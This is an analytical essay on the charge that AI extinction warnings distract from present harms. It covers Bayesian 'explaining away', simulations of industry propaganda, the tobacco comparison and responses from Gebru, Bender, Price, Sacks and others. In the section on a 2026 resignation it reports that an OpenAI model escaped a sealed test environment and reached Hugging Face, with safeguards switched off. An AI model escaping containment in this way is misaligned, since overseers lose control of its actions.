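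Suppose someone doesn't know whether sugary drinks have been driving up obesity, and whether inactivity has. She gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent, so learning about one alone tells her nothing about the other. She thinks obesity would have had a 0.1 chance of rising if neither were a cause, 0.8 if one were, and 0.9 if both were. Multiplying the probability of each combination by the chance of a rise given that combination gives the last column of this table.

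| Sugary drinks are a cause | Inactivity is a cause | Probability at the start | Chance that obesity rises | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Yes | No | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| No | Yes | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| No | No | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

The products add up to 0.65. When she learns that obesity has risen, she applies Bayes' rule and divides the sum of the products in which sugary drinks are a cause by the total, which gives (0.225 + 0.200) / 0.65, or about 0.65. (The total and the answer are nearly the same by coincidence.) The rise in obesity has rightly made her more suspicious of sugary drinks.

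Then she reads an excellent study, funded by Coca-Cola, and becomes certain that inactivity is a cause. Only the first and third rows of the table are still possible. Their products add up to 0.425, and sugary drinks are a cause only in the first, so her belief that they are a cause is now 0.225 / 0.425, or about 0.53. She has learned nothing new about sugary drinks themselves, yet most of her suspicion has gone. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The rise in obesity had made her suspect sugary drinks because something had to account for it, and now inactivity does.

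In their own version, O'Connor and Freeborn start with a belief of 0.6 for sugary drinks and 0.4 for inactivity, and the belief for sugary drinks rises to 0.77 and then falls to 0.63. They also model evidence that changes how strongly a cause acts. If a learner comes to think inactivity is a stronger cause of obesity, but her estimate of how likely obesity is stays the same, another of her estimates has to change. In their example, the chance that sugary drinks alone would produce the rise has to fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

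The learner has reasoned correctly at each step, and 0.53 is the right answer given her evidence. But if sugary drinks really are a cause, she is further from the truth than she was before she read the study. An equally good study of sugary drinks would correct this. O'Connor and Freeborn therefore attribute the problem to an unbalanced supply of evidence, with too much about the distracting cause and too little about the company's product. They add that companies tend to pick causes the public isn't already thinking about. This matters because, as the table shows, the study would have no effect on someone who was certain about inactivity from the beginning, who would go straight from 0.5 to 0.53 on learning that obesity had risen.

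Explaining away also depends on how the two causes combine. It happens here because inactivity multiplies the chance of rising obesity by eight when sugary drinks are not a cause (from 0.1 to 0.8) but by only 1.125 when they are (from 0.8 to 0.9). If the two causes instead reinforced each other, so that either one alone gave a chance of 0.2 and both together gave 0.9, learning about inactivity would raise the belief that sugary drinks are a cause from 0.79 to 0.82, and a company that publicised inactivity would weaken its own case.

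### False remedies and bad side effects

Promoting a remedy can mislead in a similar way. The sugar industry promoted research into a vaccine against tooth decay, the plastics industry oversold recycling, and cigarette makers sold filters. In O'Connor and Freeborn's example, a learner who sees tooth decay rising is 93 per cent sure that sugar is to blame. Once she believes that an effective vaccine exists, her confidence falls to 75 per cent, because sugar now seems a poorer explanation. This kind of distraction usually does require a falsehood, because a company with a working remedy would not need propaganda. O'Connor and Freeborn also include the oil industry's promises about carbon capture, though they accept that the technology might one day work. That example therefore depends on the companies' motives, which are harder to establish than whether a vaccine exists.

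Publicising a policy's side effects can mislead people without a false claim or a rival cause. One example is wind power, which American politicians with oil and gas backing have blamed for killing whales and birds. Scientists do worry about those effects. Suppose a wind farm has a 0.8 chance of a benefit worth 1 and a 0.5 chance of a harm worth −1. Its expected value is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so it is worth building. If new research raises the chance of harm to 0.9, the expected value drops to −0.1, and the project looks like a mistake even though nobody has questioned its benefits.

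The equal weights matter a great deal. If the harm to birds were only a fifth as important as the benefit to the climate, the value would fall from 0.7 to 0.62 and the wind farm would still be a good idea. A policymaker who learns of a real harm has also learned something useful. She goes wrong only if she doesn't hear the other half of the comparison, here that fossil fuels harm birds much more than turbines do.

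### Passing on only the convenient findings

An older model deals with a single question on which honest studies sometimes disagree by chance. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates a community of scientists who compare two options. One succeeds half the time. The other succeeds slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time, but nobody knows at the start that it is better. Each scientist tests whichever option she favours, shares the results with some colleagues and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Policymakers do no research and start out leaning towards the worse option. Each listens to a few scientists, and all hear from a propagandist, who sees every result and passes on only those that make the better option look bad.

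Nobody in this simulation fakes or suppresses results. In many runs, the scientists all became more than 99 per cent sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. The propagandist misleads policymakers by passing on real results that point the wrong way by chance. If the better option works 55 per cent of the time, about a quarter of studies with ten trials will show fewer than five successes. With a hundred trials, about 13 per cent of studies will show success less than half the time, and with a thousand trials, fewer than one in a thousand will. Accordingly, Weatherall and colleagues found that the propagandist had almost no effect when studies were large enough. Policymakers also did better if they listened to more scientists. Adding scientists to the community generally did not help, because a policymaker who still listened to the same few scientists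 now received more misleading results from the propagandist.

They describe the process as a tug of war. In each round, on average, the scientists multiply a policymaker's belief in the better option by a factor above 1, and the propagandist multiplies it by a factor below 1. If the product of the two factors is below 1, that belief weakens as the scientific debate goes on, so the delay that the cigarette makers bought would have been valuable to them in itself.

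Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a propagandist who runs honest experiments but publishes only the convenient results. This worked best when each study was as small as possible. With enough money for a thousand trials, a propagandist could run a thousand studies of one trial each and publish only the roughly 450 failures, so that the better option would appear never to work. Sharing other researchers' misleading chance results was often more effective, and it was also cheaper and harder to detect.

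Journalists could do some of the same damage without meaning to. When a simulated reporter gave the policymakers one result for each side in every round, the policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than when the reporter passed on every result, and never faster than when the reporter picked two at random. This raises a difficulty for one of O'Connor and Freeborn's proposals, that the law might make a company which publicises research on inactivity also mention the evidence on sugary drinks. But the reporter gave equal time to good and bad evidence on one question, while the proposed rule would tell the audience about a cause they hadn't heard of.

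The simulated policymakers take every result at face value and don't question why one source sends only results that point the same way. They can also count a study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern remained. The researchers accept that a model can't establish what happened in the tobacco case, but they think that, together with the historical record, it gives strong reason to believe the campaign helped to delay regulation. Nobody measured the campaign's effect at the time, so this is some help, but it is an inference from a simulation whose numbers don't come from the history of smoking.

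### Paying the scientists who already agree

A company can also leave the findings alone and choose which scientists to fund. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with a medical disaster. In the 1970s many cardiologists thought drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, was cautious, and his colleagues judged the drugs by whether patients survived. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured only whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks instead of years.

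Drug companies funded Morganroth, whose methods did not change after he received the money. They also funded Robert Winkle, but cancelled his contracts when he identified potentially deadly side effects. The quicker measure, whether a drug suppressed irregular heartbeats, became the usual one, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Estimates of the deaths run to tens of thousands or more. Several industry-funded researchers had helped to lead the trial, so it is hard to call them corrupt.

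Holman and Bruner simulated twenty researchers whose beliefs could not respond to being paid, which ruled out unconscious bias. Leaving patients alone succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the drug 45 per cent, but each researcher's method made both options look somewhat better or worse than they were. A company funded anyone whose method favoured the drug by more than a set amount. Those researchers then ran more trials, which influenced their colleagues, and newcomers tended to learn the methods of the most productive researchers. The more the company spent, the less likely the community was to settle on the right answer. The money had no effect if all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had no differences in method to select for.

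Holman and Bruner write that industry can bias a community "without corrupting any particular individual". In their model, public funding made things worse when it went to the most productive researchers, because industry money had helped make them productive. It helped only if the public funder ignored industry-funded work.

The Harvard nutritionists already blamed fat when the sugar foundation funded them. This is a good defence of their honesty, but by Holman and Bruner's argument the foundation's money could still have distorted the field. O'Connor and Freeborn similarly point out that many cases of industrial distraction are also cases of selection, because the company looks for scientists who are already studying the convenient cause.

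### Whether extinction talk works the same way

The calculation about sugary drinks applies only when one harm has two possible causes, and extinction isn't a cause of anything AI has done so far. If a bank's software turns down black applicants more often than white ones, the possibility that some later system will kill everyone doesn't explain those refusals. Someone who comes to believe in extinction risk therefore has no reason to think the software is less biased. She may even have a little more reason to suspect bias if she thinks both problems come from companies releasing systems they don't understand.

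Blame might be an exception. Warnings about extinction often describe AI as having goals of its own, and a listener who applies that description to a refused loan could blame the AI rather than the bank that installed it. The AI and the bank would then be rival explanations, and belief in one could lower belief in the other. But this effect would come from describing AI as having goals, and much of that talk has nothing to do with extinction.

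The remedy version fits only loosely. If a government set up tests for the most dangerous AI systems, voters might assume that someone was also dealing with fraud and biased hiring. They would be making the same kind of mistake as people who believed in the tooth decay vaccine, except that they would be wrong about what the tests cover rather than whether they work.

The argument from side effects fits best. Take a rule against biased hiring software with a 0.8 chance of a benefit worth 1, as in the wind farm example. Suppose someone persuades a legislator that the rule would also raise the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, perhaps by slowing careful companies and letting a reckless rival get ahead. If the legislator treats extinction as a loss of 1,000, the rule is now worth 0.8 − (0.001 × 1,000) = −0.2, so a tiny probability that nobody can check has reversed the decision. The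 legislator's weights are defensible, since losing everyone alive would surely be at least a thousand times worse than some biased hiring.

For this to happen, though, somebody has to argue that protecting people from present harms makes extinction more likely. The *Statement on AI Risk* contains no such argument. The same reasoning also applies to the other side. A company that dislikes a law meant to reduce extinction risk can publicise what the law would cost small firms or independent researchers, and all of it may be true. The counter-charge could rest on that even if nobody denied the risk.

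The simulations of scientific communities also fit the charge poorly. Selective sharing depends on repeated trials that sometimes point to the wrong conclusion, and human extinction can't be tested that way. Industrial selection fits more easily, because a rich donor who funds researchers already worried about extinction could enlarge their field without changing anyone's mind. But the direct result would be more research on extinction, which takes money from work on present harms only if the money would otherwise have gone there.

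Most people who make the distraction charge complain that extinction warnings draw attention and money away from present harms, not that the warnings make people doubt that biased software exists. The models can't produce that kind of loss, because their learners take in every message without effort, never get bored and can think about any number of problems. O'Connor and Freeborn come closest when they note that scientists' values, journalists' incentives and social media algorithms can all skew the selection of causes that people hear about, with no propagandist involved, but the outcome they describe is still a mistaken belief about causes. The critics' usual claim depends on extinction warnings and present harms competing for limited attention, which is a psychological and political hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

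## How critics and defenders of extinction warnings use the tobacco comparison

Few of the critics who made the distraction charge in 2023 mentioned cigarettes. Other writers made the tobacco comparison, and they have since applied it to AI companies, to people who doubt the risk of extinction and to people who warn of it. The charge could be true even if the comparison is poor, but the comparison makes the charge easier to believe because the outcome of the tobacco case is well known.

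### The charge without the cigarettes

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Within days of the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, they replied that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse (quoted in Axbom 2023). On that view, an executive who promises that AI will cure every disease distracts people as much as one who warns of extinction. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, summarised their position in its *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. It said the harms come from "the acts of people and corporations", so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

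Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google and was telling interviewers that AI might learn to destroy humanity. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said his warnings were distracting people from the handful of corporations that control the technology and decide whom it serves. She also said she had seen no support from Hinton when, by her account, Google forced her out for organising staff against a military contract (Google says she chose to leave). Paris Marx, a technology critic, made a similar complaint about Hinton in the newsletter Disconnect, and thought people should be discussing employers' power over workers instead. Hinton's record at Google is evidence about his courage, but not about whether AI is dangerous. He is also a poor example of a company distracting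 the public, because he had just given up his job at Google.

Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accuses the companies of deliberately distracting the public. On the day the *Statement on AI Risk* appeared, she tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use, bias and polluted information, and that the public should pull off the mask, as in Scooby-Doo. Goudarzi (2023) quoted the tweet in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, developed the argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, writing that companies justify their warnings with reports that direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Their examples included a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find sparks of general intelligence in OpenAI's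 GPT-4, and OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems that weren't in its training data, which outsiders couldn't check because OpenAI would not describe the data.

The complaint about secrecy is fair. But these reports made the product look more powerful than outsiders could confirm, whereas the cigarette makers' research made cigarettes look safer. Exaggerating what a product can do is a common sales tactic, and it distracts from present harms only if legislators then spend their time on the exaggerated claims.

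*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, focused on who benefits from extinction warnings. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine would make countries race to own it, which would attract investment and weaken the case for regulating the companies. It also argued that this image let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Neither objection requires anyone to be lying. The first is a prediction about governments, and a government that believed AI might kill everyone could equally decide to slow down.

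Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial recognition, objects to people who play down existing harms by saying that hypothetical ones matter more. In a book extract reproduced in AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, she says this "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She doesn't oppose preventing fatal AI systems, and she points to the campaign to ban autonomous weapons as a way to do it. The *Statement on AI Risk* ranks extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war but doesn't compare it with biased software, so whether it plays down existing harms in this way depends on how people read it.

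Several critics judge the companies' sincerity by their actions. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researchers Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that industry leaders who believed their current or next systems might wipe us out should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. Buolamwini thinks the companies could show good faith by not releasing the tools they say they fear. It's fair to question chief executives about this, but the cigarette makers' inconsistency was between what they knew and what they told the public. An AI executive who warns of extinction and keeps building may be lying, or may think that the danger is some years away or that a more careless rival would build the same thing anyway.

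The charge has also come from inside the industry. According to Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd use of our time'*, Aidan Gomez, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company Cohere, thought the debate about human extinction was wasting "the public's mind space". If extinction warnings are good for AI companies, it's odd that the head of one would want them to stop. Perhaps they help some companies and hurt others, but then a critic has to say which companies benefit and how.

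### Paying the people who study the harm

The most detailed comparison between technology and tobacco companies predates the 2023 warnings and isn't about extinction. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examines how technology companies fund academics, especially those who study the ethics of AI. The title refers to Project Whitecoat, a covert Philip Morris scheme to find European scientists who might testify against rules on secondhand smoke.

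Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla list four things the cigarette makers got from funding universities: a reputation for responsibility, a say in the universities' decisions, influence over what scientists studied, and a supply of sympathetic experts. They look for the same four in the technology industry. They compare the Frank Statement with Mark Zuckerberg's promise to Congress that Facebook would take its responsibilities more seriously, made after foreign agents had used the site to influence the 2016 election. They also checked who organised the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, the top machine learning conference. From 2015 to 2019, all but one had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company, and the exception featured four heads of AI from big banks.

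Their main evidence comes from the websites and published CVs of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They recorded whether each person had ever won a grant or award from one of fourteen technology companies.

| Faculty group | Funded | Not funded | No information | Share funded, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
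| Works on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Has published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

People usually quote the last figure, 58 per cent, which covers the 33 ethics authors for whom there was information. Depending on the other 16, the true share among all 49 could be anywhere from 39 to 71 per cent. A wider measure, which also counts doctoral funding, internships and past jobs, gives 97 per cent. But the AI faculty as a whole had the same 58 per cent rate of direct funding. On the wider measure their rate was 88 per cent, a difference of about three people among the 33. The companies were paying for AI research in general, and nothing in the table suggests that they singled out their critics. Abdalla and Abdalla included the middle row because they saw that the companies' growing interest in AI might explain the pattern.

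Holman and Bruner's simulations showed that money can distort a field even if nobody intends it to. Abdalla and Abdalla think tech companies' grants encourage researchers to treat fairness as a mathematical problem with a technical solution. They explicitly do not claim that the companies are trying to influence academics, because they can't prove it without files like those released through the tobacco lawsuits.

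They also say openly why they chose tobacco. Early readers couldn't see how funding might sway research, and thought peer review would prevent it. Mentioning cigarettes gave those readers a "negative gut reaction" and made them think harder. That may be a reasonable way to alert a complacent profession, but it relies on the tobacco industry's guilt, and readers can easily apply that judgment to the new case and forget the caveat.

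In *We've been here before!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest argues that AI companies are lying to sell their products, as many companies have before, and that there is much reason to think they mislead people "knowingly". Her tobacco examples are well chosen. Philip Morris ran a ten-year "sound science" campaign in the 1990s to create controversy about whether environmental toxins cause disease, and in 2021 Philip Morris International bought a company that makes inhalers for people with lung disease. For the AI industry, though, she cites the Grey Hoodie Project, which does not claim that companies mislead people knowingly. Her strongest point is about the burden of proof, since she sees no reason to assume that this industry is more honest than the others. That is a good reason to demand the companies' files, but it can't replace the evidence those files might contain.

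Neither work accuses anyone of using extinction as a distraction. The Grey Hoodie figures count somewhat against that accusation, since they show technology companies paying people who study present harms.

### Advertising danger instead of denying it

Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, thinks AI companies have reversed the cigarette makers' method. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* starts with the cigarette executives' call for more research, a tactic he notes technology companies still use. In a trial in March 2026 over whether social media is designed to be addictive, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. But when the subject is AI, executives announce that their own tools might end civilisation, whereas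 even the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a catastrophe.

Kayser-Bril thinks the extinction warnings were meant to make current risks look small and to suggest that only the companies building such powerful machines could control them. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes, which threatened the companies' profits. In March Elon Musk and other executives backed the Future of Life Institute's call for a moratorium, but none of them observed it. By September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was repeating the wording of the *Statement on AI Risk*. She then praised the voluntary rules the companies had designed in the United States, and some months later pushed to weaken the act.

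Kayser-Bril thanks Robert Proctor, among others, for help with the article. Proctor isn't responsible for its argument, but it does fit part of his work. The tactic Kayser-Bril describes is closer to the "red herring research" of the Council for Tobacco Research than to manufactured doubt, since nobody in his account denies a danger. But the council drew attention to hazards other than cigarettes, such as radon and carpet fumes, while extinction warnings concern the AI industry's own product.

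The evidence is a sequence of events, which would look much the same if von der Leyen had repeated the sentence because hundreds of scientists and executives had signed it. The broken moratorium is also weak evidence of duplicity, because calling for everyone to stop together doesn't commit anyone to stopping alone. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that executives saw the story working and pushed ahead with it, and that politicians and journalists found it easier to relate to than statistical bias. If so, people spread the story for various reasons, and only some of those people had anything to gain.

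AlgorithmWatch had published a more philosophical version of the argument the previous autumn. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate our decisions. They argue that if even a one per cent chance of affecting countless future generations outweighs anything that happens now, long-term risks and present harms can't be balanced, however good people's intentions are. This is the same reversal as with the hiring rule in the last section, applied to priorities in general. It is a strong objection to anyone who reasons that way, but many people who fear extinction don't. Someone who expects to live another forty years can worry about AI killing people in the next ten without caring much about the year 3000.

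Loi and colleagues also think this ethic suits the companies because it concentrates on dangers that don't threaten profits. If AI stays under control, the companies make money, and if it doesn't, everyone is dead and profits are irrelevant. This overlooks what governments might do before either outcome. A legislature that believed the warnings could require licenses for the largest systems, cap their size or halt them, any of which would hurt a company's next quarterly results.

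### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

The charge returned in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of extinction in the next ten years above 10 per cent. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that this figure was "not unreasonable".

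The science writer Philip Ball replied within days in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith and objected mainly to the interviewers. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, Coxon cited a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had got out of a sealed test environment and reached the data platform Hugging Face. Ball complained that anybody who read the news could have said the same, and that nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at 10 per cent.

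Ball also objects that stories about rogue machines put the blame in the wrong place. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. People who say the AI "went rogue" are blaming the machine's character for the company's carelessness. I think this is the best point in the article, and it resembles the loan example in the last section, where blaming the software excuses the bank. But someone worried about extinction could agree with all of it, because much of their worry is about a careless company with a model that looks for ways out.

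Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, as saying that talk of existential threats may create a convenient smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". Evidence that Coxon is sincere can't refute this version of the charge, because it doesn't depend on intent. But this version also gets little support from the tobacco comparison, since the cigarette makers' case is famous for showing intent.

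By October, Ball had a theory of how sincere people could still serve the industry. His *We're all going to die, but not from AI* described a "narrative capture" in which Silicon Valley had spent years encouraging a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, until the men came to believe it themselves. That could well be true of some of them, but the theory is hard to test because it can explain an executive who doubts the danger as cynically selling a myth and one who fears it as believing his own publicity.

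Bender, too, was still making the charge in 2026. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she told the BBC in May that AI companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that takes attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

Coxon doesn't fit easily into either side's use of the tobacco case. Like Merrell Williams, he left an organisation and publicly accused it of endangering people. But Williams disclosed documents that contradicted the company's public statements, whereas Coxon gave an opinion much like one in a statement his former employer's chief executive had signed three years earlier.

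### The counter-charge and the reply to Nature

Five years before the *Statement on AI Risk*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, asked whether technology companies might copy cigarette makers by casting doubt on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the question better, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public for some other purpose, such as avoiding regulation. He recognised that the same statement can serve both purposes.

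At that time he found very little politicised scepticism. Sceptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and most of the argument took place politely in journals. One sceptic who had quoted a comparison between Nick Bostrom and Donald Trump later apologised for it. Of 45 projects trying to build AI with general intelligence, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. The clearest hints of an ulterior motive came from academics. AI had lost funding when its grand predictions failed (a critical report in 1973 led the British government to slash its support), so researchers had reason to discourage any extravagant claims. Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg had both expressed scepticism, but that alone doesn't show their motives.

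In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Baum warned that campaigns of deliberate falsehood about superintelligence could attract a lot of money, though so far there were "only hints of such behavior by AI corporations". He expected more of it if regulation began to threaten profits, and thought the result might resemble ExxonMobil's split between its scientists and its publicity. He also wrote that governments or even concerned citizens might spread falsehoods to steer the debate, so the test applies to both sides. He recorded one case in which superintelligence itself served as the distraction, when Oren Cass, an American policy writer, cited it as a reason not to worry about climate change.

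Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, told the Guardian in May 2024 that industry lobbying was drawing attention away from the risk of extinction, much as tobacco lobbying had delayed regulation. He was already interested in the comparison. An earlier 80,000 Hours podcast, *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution led him to work on AI*, lists "Big Tobacco" among its topics, and in 2023 he sent a study on the subject to the journalist David Sirota. Sirota's *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco* reports that Tegmark compared the situation to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which experts talk up the benefits of a comet that is about to hit the earth.

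Sirota quotes the Grey Hoodie Project's figures of 58 and 97 per cent as proof that companies have infiltrated the institutions that study AI, "with little regard for the potentially catastrophic downsides". But Abdalla and Abdalla didn't ask the professors in their study about catastrophe, and "AI ethics" in their figures refers mostly to research on fairness and social impact. Guest can therefore use the study against companies that hide present harms, while Sirota uses it against companies that hide the risk of extinction. Companies that fund a large share of a field might bias it in either direction, or both, and the study can't show which.

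Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, and Matthew Connelly answered Nature within weeks, defending the warnings in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). They were also defending their own field, since Connelly was director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They found it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Their main argument, which Price developed in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

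Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. NASA officials were scornful, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100. For AI, with eight billion lives at stake, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on the risk, based on commercial aviation, of about one in ten million, the rate of serious accidents per flight. He therefore considers it reckless for Nature to call the warnings "fearmongering" and compare them to a magician's sleight of hand, since he thinks it couldn't possibly have had the expertise to rule out the danger.

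The Challenger comparison has an advantage over the tobacco one because it doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. NASA's managers were under pressure to launch and didn't want to hear bad news. Price admits that the comparison also has a weakness. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and nobody with equal knowledge disagreed with them, whereas in AI there are major figures on both sides.

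Price has a good answer to anyone who dismisses the danger because of who is warning about it, but he doesn't really answer Nature's worry about the effects of discussing it. A risk can easily meet his standard while discussion of it keeps lawmakers from taking up a law on facial recognition, and he agrees that time and money are limited. His rule also puts honest sceptics in an uncomfortable position, since he thinks even experts need an exceedingly strong case before they dismiss the danger. That comes close to treating doubt as suspicious, which de Melo-Martín and Intemann feared would result from the search for manufactured doubt.

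Price considers the objection that if the bar is low enough, almost anything could be forbidden once someone claimed it might be disastrous. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. But those probabilities are estimates like Hubinger's, which Ball thinks has no basis. Price would say that rough expert judgement is often all we have, as with the shuttle. The shuttle had flown before, though, and its seals could be inspected.

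### The warnings as a paid campaign

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused people who warn of extinction from AI of manufacturing opinion. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he attributed Americans' distrust of AI to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars to spend. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traced much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. By far the largest donor she identified was Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, which replied that it supports thoughtful, nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognise.

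As evidence that the money had an effect, Sacks cited survey figures showing that 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39 per cent in the United States. The two countries differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the money has produced surprisingly little fear of extinction, and Sacks is blaming it for worries that Gebru or Whittaker would think reasonable.

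Technology companies have used this kind of argument before. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Google dismissed the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog that had criticized it, because Google's rival Oracle was funding the group. They found this ironic, since Google was conceding that corporate money warps research. Sacks makes the same concession about philanthropic money. It's fair to ask who funded any research, but Adelstein is right that it isn't an argument against a risk that some wealthy people agree the risk is real.

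Like the critics of 2023, Sacks thinks a small, well-funded circle has persuaded the public to fear an imaginary danger. But Hanna and Bender want legislators to turn from extinction to present harms, while Sacks wants as little regulation as possible of either. By Baum's definition, his scepticism would count as politicised if its purpose is to protect the industry he invests in, but he may simply believe what he says.

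### Where the comparisons hold and where they break

The table sets the three accusations beside the original.

| Accusation | Who would gain | What the accused say about the danger | How settled the danger is | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers manufactured doubt | Companies selling cigarettes | Nobody has proved it | Settled for most scientists by 1964 | Internal documents, tested in court |
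| AI companies use extinction as a distraction | Companies facing laws on present harms | Extinction is a serious risk | Many present harms documented, extinction disputed | Timing, and conduct that doesn't match the warnings |
| AI companies steer attention away from extinction | Companies facing limits on powerful systems | Varies by company | Disputed | Funding of academics |
| Donors manufacture fear of extinction | Advocacy groups and the causes they favour | Extinction is a serious risk | Disputed | A map of grants |

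Cigarette makers stood to gain when smokers believed their reassurance, because those smokers might go on buying. The counter-charge rests on a similarly simple motive, since a company that wants to build the largest possible system gains if legislators think the danger is science fiction. A company gains less directly from announcing the danger. The announcement might impress investors, as Ball suspects, or win the company a seat when officials write the rules, but it might also frighten customers or bring in a law that closes the laboratory. On the question of who profits, the counter-charge is closer to the tobacco case than the distraction charge is.

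The comparison fits much less well when it comes to who denies the danger. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, points out that Elon Musk and executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. The AI companies clearly have no common line like the one the cigarette makers agreed on at the Plaza Hotel. Someone making the counter-charge can accuse particular people, such as Gomez or Sacks, of denial, but can hardly accuse the whole industry. A company that admits the danger can still lobby against laws to reduce it, but that would be more like the oil companies' later arguments for delay than the cigarette makers' claim that the harm of smoking was an "open question".

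The trial that Kayser-Bril describes, which concerned present harms, is the closest match to cigarette makers' denials. Companies sold a product, people said it had hurt them, and the companies' experts called the evidence too weak. This would support the distraction charge if a single company disputed its present harms while advertising the risk of extinction. Meta disputed its present harms, but none of its leaders signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. Google comes nearest, since it owns both YouTube, whose experts argued in court, and Google DeepMind, whose chief executive signed. But Neuendorf's objection about Exxon and Mobil applies here, since two parts of a business can contradict each other without anyone being two-faced.

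The cigarette makers were denying a harm for which the evidence was strong and growing. The evidence is also strong for some present harms of AI, including the wrongful arrests and housing discrimination that Hanna and Bender list. Others are harder to prove. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that it's much easier to point to a person whom smoking killed than to show that a recommendation algorithm is hurting democracy, and that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

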